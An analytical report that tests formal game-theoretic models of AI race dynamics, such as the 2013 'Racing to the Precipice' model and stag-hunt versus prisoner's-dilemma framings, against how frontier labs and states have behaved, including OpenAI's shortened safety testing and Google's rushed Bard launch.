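# How well do formal models of AI race dynamics predict what labs and states do?

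## What race models claim and how a prediction can be tested

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which rivals compete to reach a technology first and can go faster by taking more risk. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, and economists have used it since the 1970s to study firms racing for patents. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied it to the developers of advanced AI. Many models have followed, some of them about frontier labs, the companies whose AI systems are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others are about states, nearly always the United States and China.

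Almost all race models assume a trade-off between safety and speed, in which effort spent on precautions slows a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that holds back a model for more testing and may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Researchers can now check how far that pressure explains what labs and states do against about a decade of their conduct.

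### The parts of a race model

A race model needs players, a prize, a choice between care and speed, and a rule for working out what the players will choose. For example, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that are building a dangerous military technology. Each starts with a research capability x and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance in the race by one unit, so performance is k = x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both sides. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if disaster strikes, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. Here η (eta) is enmity, or how much worse a state considers a rival's safe win than its own.

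State i beats state j with probability e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)), where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. As m grows, the better performer's probability of winning approaches 1.

Two equally capable states at full safety, with m = 5, each have a 50 percent chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance rises to 73 percent, but a win would then carry a one-in-five risk of disaster. The cut raises that state's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.58 under total enmity (η = 1), but lowers it from 0.75 to 0.72 when η is 0.5.

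Many models also assume a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats this as one end of a scale, with a lottery that ignores who arrives first at the other end. In its main scenario, which lies between the two, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the commercial prize 55 percent of the time.

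To make a forecast, modellers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory identifies which combinations would be stable given what each person wants, but Roussel and colleagues are explicit that it does not predict which shop your friend will choose.

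### One payoff, two forecasts

Suppose two labs each choose between care and haste. In each cell below, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 from care and 4 from haste. If Lab B is hasty, Lab A gets 0 from care and 1 from haste. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so each lab does better by being hasty whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore joint haste, which gives each lab 1, although joint care would give each 3. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

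If the 4 drops to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, a lab facing a careful rival gets 3 from care and 2 from haste, so joint care becomes an equilibrium. Joint haste remains one, because a lab facing a hasty rival still gets 1 from haste and 0 from care. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Some AI papers call it a trust dilemma.

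The trust required depends on how much a lab gains from haste when its rival is careful. Suppose that outcome is worth 2. If Lab A thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is worth 3p on average and haste is worth 2p + (1 − p), so care is better once p exceeds one half. If the outcome is worth 2.5 instead, the labs need two-thirds confidence in each other, and at 2.9 they need 91 percent. Above 3, no amount of trust is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

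The forecast depends on what a hasty lab gains over a careful one, and nobody has measured that. An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, breaks the payoff into parts. W is the value of winning with an AI under control, D is the loss if the winner loses control, and q is the chance of that happening. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only when q is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and becomes a stag hunt once q reaches it. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad.

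The literature disagrees about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that a race between states is a trust dilemma, because racing threatens a state's own survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and then argue that winning might not let a state dominate the others. When they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 to reflect this, racing is no longer the dominant choice. They ask readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order, which is fair, but the two camps disagree about that order.

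Public statements do not settle which game the labs are playing either. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to joint haste, so they would give the same answer. The two games differ in whether a lab would keep to a pause once it was sure the others would, and a panel answer does not show this because it does not bind the lab.

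### Numbers, directions and insights

Race models support claims of very different strength. A point prediction names a quantity or a specific outcome. Gan's paper gives several numbers that look like point predictions, but Gan says they "are not estimates". In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule on research would lengthen it to 69 months. The 18 months is an input, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and then set the strength of the contest so that the model gives that share. This is calibration, choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces given facts, and the reproduced facts don't count as predictions. Gan also fixed the share of computing power spent on safety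 at 5 percent by assumption, although this is the quantity one would most like a race model to predict.

A directional prediction is a claim about which way behaviour moves when one condition changes. For example, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) predict in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Researchers can test this without knowing the payoffs by comparing how the other firms divided their resources before and after a new firm entered.

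Even the direction of a predicted effect can depend on a model's assumptions. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause firms to launch prematurely, but can also cause them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments.

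Some race models are offered only as insight into a mechanism. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. No observation of a lab could refute this result, since it establishes only that such conduct can be rational, not that any lab is in that position.

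Modellers often defend their work on this last ground. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of a race for AI supremacy, gives the lack of sufficient data as the reason for modelling. Roussel and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and realism that inevitably leaves out important things. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, summarising their model for the Effective Altruism Forum, warn readers not to update too strongly on any one model, "including our own!", and urge them to test its assumptions against real races.

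It is reasonable to defend these models as tools for clarification, but a model that only clarifies gives no reason, by itself, to expect labs to cut corners or states to keep a treaty. Yet most of these papers also recommend policies, such as disclosing capabilities or limiting the number of developers. Recommending a rule because it will make developers more careful involves a directional prediction, and evidence of how developers have behaved can count against it.

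### Why the record is hard to read

Predictions about AI races are hard to test mainly because safety effort is mostly hidden. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of future systems. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, outsiders learned from press reports in 2024 that the company had apparently not kept the promise. Without those reports, the pledge would still look like evidence of safety effort. Observers therefore rely on proxies such as published safety policies, research papers and release dates. Release dates are also a poor measure of speed, because labs have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the researchers could see every safe and unsafe choice, although the people making those choices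 were not running frontier labs.

Predictions are also hard to test because there are few labs, and we can't observe what they would have done under other conditions. When a new competitor appears, better chips, new investors and new techniques tend to arrive in the same months, which makes the competitor's effect hard to isolate. Emery-Xu and colleagues turn to historical cases, which they classify by whether capabilities were secret or public and whether the gap to the leader was large or small. They give one case for each of the four combinations, using South Africa's nuclear programme, the missile race, the space race and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it, since the modellers knew how each had ended. They also admit that decisiveness, on which many of their results depend, is difficult to quantify, and suggest inferring it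 from how much certainty officials and scientists expressed at the time.

If nobody has measured the payoffs, a modeler can adjust them after the fact to fit what happened. For the two labs in the table, setting the missing number to 4 explains a rush, and setting it to 2 explains restraint. The same problem arises in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. Fudenberg and Koh compare two possible equilibria, racing and mutual pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only mutual pacing is when it is high, and both are in a middle range. A race is therefore consistent with low or middling risk, and restraint with middling or high risk, so neither outcome can refute the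 model without a separate measure of the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues observed that top labs published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, "defying the predictions" of the 2013 model. They then built a version in which progress involves luck, so that cutting corners gives less of an advantage and close rivals can stay careful. The revision is sensible, but the observation that prompted it can't count as a successful prediction of the new model, so testing that model requires new evidence.

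Several models also often predict the same action. The heads of AI companies have called for regulation while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago Harris (2026) that a self-interested firm may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to match its rivals. A public-spirited firm would also ask for regulation, as would an incumbent hoping to keep newcomers out, which some critics suspect is the motive.

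### When race talk changes the race

Officials and executives read about races, and what they read can affect how they act. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and warned that either could encourage corner-cutting on safety or raise the risk of conflict. The stag hunt shows how talk alone could have this effect, even if the payoffs stay the same. If each side hears often enough that the other is racing, its confidence that the other will be careful drops below one half, and haste becomes the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubted in 2025 that a race to human-level AI had begun, feared a self-fulfilling prophecy of this sort.

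Officials and technology companies do describe AI as a race. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the US defence secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and "speed wins". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It is harder to say how much this has changed behaviour, since companies with money at stake had reasons to hurry anyway. Still, a government that races because its advisers told it the game was a prisoner's dilemma will make their forecast come true, even if the game was a stag hunt. Warnings about a race can also lead people to seek a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned Washington to support an international way of slowing development,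 citing the competitive pressure that race models describe, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### How each case is graded

Of the ten cases that follow, seven concern AI. The other three come from fields where researchers have tested similar models against data for longer: research races, arms races and war, and political forecasting. Each case first describes the model, its prediction and what would count against that prediction. It then reports what happened and other explanations that fit the same facts.

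Each prediction is judged right, wrong or not tested. It is right if labs or states behaved as the model implied when they could visibly have done otherwise, and wrong if they did otherwise while the model's conditions held. It is not tested if those conditions never arose or the relevant behaviour was not visible. Facts used to calibrate the model do not count. A right prediction does not show that the model's explanation is correct, since a lab can do what a model predicts for reasons the model leaves out.

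A useful model also has to beat a baseline, which is a simple forecast such as "no change" or a coin toss. Coin tosses can do well on directional predictions. On ten independent predictions with two possible outcomes each, they get seven or more right about 17 percent of the time. Chance is even harder to rule out in the AI cases, which are not independent because the same few labs appear in most of them.

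## More labs, more information, less safety? The 2013 model and the field since 2015

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, concluded that an AI race becomes more dangerous as more teams join, as the teams grow more hostile to each other, and as they learn more about each other's abilities. They found that it becomes safer when skill matters more than willingness to take risks. They published two years before OpenAI was founded, so unlike later modellers they could not base their assumptions on the behaviour of today's frontier labs.

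### The model step by step

The 2013 model has n teams. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ (mu), and picks a level of safety s from 0 to 1. A team scores c − s, its AI works with probability s, and the team values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues later kept the same scores and payoffs in their model of two states. But the 2013 race involves no luck, so the team with the highest score always builds the first AI.

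The larger μ is, the more capability matters in deciding the winner. If μ is 10, capability alone can make scores differ by up to ten points, while dropping every precaution adds only one point, so it seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, dropping every precaution nearly always changes who wins.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then faces the same problem, picks the same safety level s, and wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

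- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains it εse/μ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk ε of disaster. The cut therefore costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en)

and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. Extra teams lower s through the cost, not the gain. A team in a field of ten wins only a tenth of the time, so it seldom ends up deploying the riskier system it has built, but a cut improves its chances as much as it would in a field of two.

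If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In this case, strong teams are more careful than weak ones because they will probably win anyway and would then face any risk they had added by cutting safety.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level s depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected utility of s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if its lead is large enough. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the number of teams n grows.

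With μ = 1, the probability of disaster works out as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In the 2013 model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, but it isn't always highest when they know everything. When enmity is 0.5, two teams run a lower risk if each knows both teams' strengths than if each knows only its own. Information also matters less when there are more teams. With five fully hostile teams, moving from no information to full information raises the risk by only three percentage points.

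The claim about numbers also has an exception, because extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less.

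### How many labs, how close, and how visible to each other

Testing the claim that more labs means less safety requires a count of labs and a measure of each lab's precautions before and after the count rose. Testing the claim about information requires a record of what labs can learn about each other. For the public-information case, the model more specifically predicts that a leader will take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

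The number of racers depends on which projects count as racing. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects that aimed to build AI that could reason across a wide range of domains. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Part of the increase came from the 2020 survey finding many projects that the earlier one had missed. Few of the 72 had any prospect of finishing first.

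A narrower count, by the research group Epoch AI, includes only models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only one. By about the middle of 2025 there were 33, from 12 developers, including Huawei and the oil company Aramco. But this threshold gets easier to reach every year. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 22 times as much computing power to train Grok-3 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so matching GPT-4's scale in 2025 did not put a company at the frontier.

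Counting the labs close behind the leader is more useful. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, scores 150. By June 2026, six other companies had matched or passed that score: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot.

Leads have also become short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, and no model since has stayed there much more than three months. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The count is by model, so it can include a lab replacing its own leading model, and labs may have held the lead for somewhat longer.

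Users' votes also suggest that the field is tight. On a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, the top model scored about 12 percent above the tenth in early 2024 and 5 percent above it a year later, according to Scientific American. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that only 22 points separated Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI on that leaderboard by March 2026. With that gap, users would prefer the leader's answer about 53 percent of the time. Yet xAI, second on the leaderboard, was behind at least seven other labs on Epoch's index that spring, so rivals can see that the field is tight but not exactly who is ahead.

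Any lab can now test a rival's model on the day it comes out, which was impossible in 2013, when there was little to test. But the results are noisy. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42 percent of the questions invalid on one widely used mathematics test, and research suggesting that adapting models to a leaderboard accounts for some of their standing on it. Developers have also become more secretive about how they build models. A Fudan University commentary on Stanford's 2026 figures notes that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. Labs therefore know much more about the models their rivals sell than about those still in training, which puts them somewhere between private and public information. In the 2013 model, moving from private to public information can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity.

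Enmity has no published measure, though lawsuits, joint research and shared investors might be rough signs of it. Executives presumably don't see a competitor's safe success as being as bad as a catastrophe, which would put e below 1, but this is a guess. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the public-information game with a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a pledge would lower enmity by making a rival's victory less bad for everyone else.

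The importance of skill is just as hard to estimate. Training compute is a useful proxy for capability, as Epoch AI explains, so money and engineering clearly matter a lot. But the model's predictions depend on how differences between labs in money and engineering compare with the advantage from skipping precautions. When leads last seven weeks, saving a month on testing can decide which lab is first.

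### What labs have done about safety

The longest-running published ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In its first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. By December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a C+. The table lists the grades of the eight companies that appear in both of the latest editions, alongside each company's best capability score. The grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the capability scores from Epoch AI.

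| Company | Capability, June 2026 | Safety score, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 0.88 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 0.47 | D | F |
| xAI | 148.9 | 0.65 | D | F |

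OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have better grades than in 2024, although the field has become more crowded. But in the seven months to July 2026, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Changes in the index may explain part of the fall. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and xAI, for the first time, did not return its survey. The panel also changed slightly, adding Robert Trager, who co-wrote one of the race models that followed the 2013 one.

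More strikingly, the companies' ranking by capability is almost the same as their ranking by safety, differing only in three pairs of neighbours that swap places. This matches the model's prediction that stronger teams are more careful when teams know their own strength but not their rivals'. So close a match is unlikely to be chance, but wealth is a good alternative explanation. The leading labs have more staff, more lawyers and more regulators watching them, so they would probably publish more about safety even if they never thought about the race. A simple baseline in which richer labs do more of everything predicts the same order.

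The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its leadership is also not neutral about what causes low grades. In a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter, its president, Max Tegmark, blames "a race to the bottom" between unregulated companies.

Testing time is closer to what the model describes, because a lab that tests for longer releases later. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company now gave testers only days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, said, "This is when we should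 be more cautious, not less." The system being tested was o3, and the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

This is the closest the record comes to a before-and-after test. The same company cut its precautions when its lead was much smaller, and insiders named its rivals as the reason. It had an incentive to test faster, since a six-month test in 2025 would have lasted longer than three typical stays at the top combined. But the number of labs, the size of the lead and the flow of information all changed between 2023 and 2025, so the episode cannot show which of them mattered. Days of testing are also an imperfect measure of care, because automated tests can cover in a week what took people months, and a model that resembles its predecessor may need less new testing.

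In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked labs for the longest time any outside tester had with a model before release. The two labs that answered both chose "more than two weeks", from options that went up to more than five weeks. Because the question asked about the longest time, the answers don't show how long testers usually had. OpenAI also said that outsiders finished their tests only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff.

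Safety documents have gaps as well. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework in mid-2026. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. Missing documents are a sign of low effort only if a lab that did the work would have written them, and Chinese companies in particular answer to regulators who may want other things.

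Staffing and spending would be better measures, but the labs disclose little about either. In its survey, the institute asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without giving numbers, while Z.ai reported "10+". In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI's risks as one focus. The share that will go to safety is unknown, as is OpenAI's own safety spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. A similar estimate for safety research would test the model far better than any grade.

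Another approach is to rate the products instead of the companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The scoring began only in December 2026, so there are no earlier scores to compare with the growth of the field. A model could also score well because it understands requests better, even if its developer never slowed down for safety.

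### Effort, need and risk

The 2013 model has no separate variable for safety effort. A single number, s, stands for the precautions a team takes, the speed it gives up, and the probability that its AI is safe. If the model is read as predicting that effort falls as labs multiply, it is wrong, because labs almost certainly do more about safety than they did in 2015, when none of them published a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues treated the model as wrong for roughly this reason.

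Safety effort and s can move in different directions. Suppose a system needs 20 units of safety work to be fully safe and its developer does 10, so s is 0.5. A few years later, a more capable system needs 100 units and the developer does 30. Effort has tripled, but s has dropped to 0.3.

The need for safety work seems to have grown quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could be under $50 a run. Fudan University reports that recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in the latest count it gives, although wider use and better reporting would also raise that number. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) concludes that work on responsible AI is growing but "is not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment".

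On this reading, the model may be right about risk even though it is wrong about effort. But a defender could then dismiss any increase in safety effort by supposing that the need for it had grown faster. Ruling that out would require an independent measure of the need. For instance, outside experts could estimate how much testing a system required before learning how much it got. Expert grades partly account for the need, because a panel judging whether precautions are adequate considers the danger. However, the institute lets each reviewer decide how to weigh the indicators, so a falling grade could reflect less work, more danger or a stricter reviewer.

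The speed a lab gives up for safety is easier to observe than either need or risk. The score in the model is c − s, so a lab that chooses more safety finishes later than it could have. Researchers could record how long each lab holds a finished model before using or selling it, and compare that with the size of its lead. OpenAI's shorter testing fits the model's prediction, but the restrictions that companies placed on some of their strongest models in 2026, while rivals were close, fit only if something besides the race had changed.

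### One finish line or many releases

The model describes a single race that ends for good, in which only the winner's safety matters. But since 2023 the labs have raced repeatedly, and the leading labs have kept competing after losing. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models that anyone can download have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

In the 2013 model, a careless team that loses the race does no harm. If many labs deploy powerful systems, each of them can cause a disaster, so adding labs could increase the danger even without the corner-cutting that the model describes. For example, if nine labs each release a system with an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37 percent.

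Repeated competition can also encourage labs to be careful. A lab that loses one round can try again a few weeks later, so each round is worth less, and customers remember failures. As the leading models converge, competition shifts towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields, according to Stanford HAI. Some of the work that makes a system reliable also makes it safer, so some safety work can help a lab compete.

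The effect of information may even reverse. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms advance repeatedly, hidden capabilities made it harder to sustain a slower pace. Firms that are trying to hold back together need to see whether the other is doing so. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once and never meet again, so they have no joint restraint to sustain.

Armstrong and colleagues could reply that they modelled the race to the first "proper AI", and that everything released so far may be preliminary. That is a fair reply, but it means that the record since 2015 cannot confirm the model either. It also implies that if labs come to believe the next system will settle the contest, we should expect them to become less careful than they were when they expected another round.

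The claims about enmity, information and the weight of skill therefore remain untested. The claim about the number of labs is wrong about effort and untested for risk. The prediction that a shrinking lead reduces precautions matched OpenAI's testing between 2023 and 2025, but this evidence covers only one company and relies on anonymous sources. The prediction that stronger labs are more careful matched the 2026 grades, but it did no better than a guess based on wealth.

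## ChatGPT, Google's response and the models that were held back

Teams in the 2013 model choose how careful to be but cannot delay a release. Several real developers have kept finished systems to themselves for months. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled that decision in *Safety Not Guaranteed* to find out whether the leader or the follower in a race takes bigger risks. They dated their draft November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not have fitted the model to Google's response.

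### Deploy now or wait

The model has two rival states, though a footnote extends the logic to technology firms. Each rival's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed probability of rising one level after each round. In each round, each rival sees the other's level and decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version.

The most powerful version a rival can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀. A version one level weaker has a lower probability, δ₁, but is less likely to win the race. A follower at level 1 has no weaker version to use, so it must either accept the risk δ₀ or wait. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1. Since e is below 1, each side would rather lose than cause a disaster.

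Suppose a follower at level 1 is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e, where e is its enmity. If it deploys, it ends the race with probability p, in victory or disaster, and otherwise fails harmlessly. Deploying is then worth −δ₀ − (1 − p)e, which is better than waiting if pe > δ₀. With p = 0.5 and δ₀ = 0.2, a follower with enmity of 0.8 deploys and one with enmity of 0.3 waits. Waiting is more attractive if the follower has any chance of catching up.

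Stafford and colleagues prove that the product pe also determines when the race is most dangerous. If pe is no more than 2δ₁, both sides can wait until the technology is safe. At somewhat higher values, the follower still waits, but the danger rises if it catches up, because both sides then deploy their weaker versions. Above a further threshold, the follower gambles, and the race becomes safer if the follower catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. The proof requires δ₁ to be low, δ₀ to be intermediate, and research to be either slow enough or fast enough. When there are several equilibria, the proof considers only the safest, so the result describes the best case.

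The leader's behaviour is harder to predict. Depending on the parameter values, it may wait, deploy a weaker version or deploy its strongest one. A reckless follower may even make the leader hurry, since winning ends the race before the follower can cause a disaster.

The paper's other main result is that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of its examples, enmity is 0.3 and the follower is one level behind. If the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster, both sides can hold off, and deploy only the weaker version if the follower catches up. The probability of disaster is then about 4 percent. If researchers cut the risk from the most powerful version to 16 percent, the only equilibrium is for both sides to deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the probability of disaster rises to about 17 percent. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the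 race more dangerous than it was at 22 percent. This effect, known as risk compensation, is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile rivals are already deploying their riskiest versions.

A capable follower that had a lot to lose and stayed careful would be evidence against the model. Google looked like one in late 2022.

### Google's code red

Google had been building chatbots for years without releasing them. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky for the public, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article carried by Communications Today. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the Times that Google had a successor, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT.

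OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. An insider quoted by Inside Retail remembered suddenly having to ship it in two weeks. The company did not seem to expect much from it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as "an early demo", and its president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored by it", according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

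At a Google staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity by keeping LaMDA back. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, replied that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, Entrepreneur reported. But management declared a "code red" that month. A panel of executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, Google's founders returned to review strategy, and the company planned more than 20 new products for 2023, according to the Deccan Herald. An internal presentation described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept, the Khaleej Times reported.

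*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored products on their readiness for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her team that child safety still required a perfect score, but suggested that 80 or 85 percent might now be enough for fairness, instead of 99.

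Google's chatbot, Bard, made a factual error when the company unveiled it in February 2023. Google said the error showed the need for rigorous testing and that a programme with outside testers was starting that week, according to TechRadar's *Google Bard's first costly error shows AI chatbots aren't yet ready*. In March, two reviewers recommended blocking the release. Gennai removed their recommendation and played down the risks, two people told the New York Times. She replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead and that she had added risks to the document. Senior executives approved a limited launch, and Google opened a waiting list on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

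This is good evidence that a company lowered its standards in response to a rival. The same managers were applying the same scoring system, and the change came within weeks, which leaves little time for other causes. Much of the account comes from unhappy employees, and others at Google thought that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the employees' unhappiness doesn't easily explain the presentation and the fairness scores. The haste also fits laboratory evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

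It is less clear that Google was a follower in the model's sense. A follower in the model knows less about the technology, but Google's researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT. Google was behind only in having a popular product. Its knowledge was roughly level with OpenAI's, and the model predicts that level rivals will be more careful than a desperate follower. The model fits only if Google's position in the race depended on what the public was using.

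Microsoft also acted before ChatGPT was released. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready. That autumn the company began breaking up one of its largest ethics teams, moving most members elsewhere in October. Microsoft had long been far behind Google in search, so it may have been taking a risk to catch up, but ChatGPT can't have prompted it.

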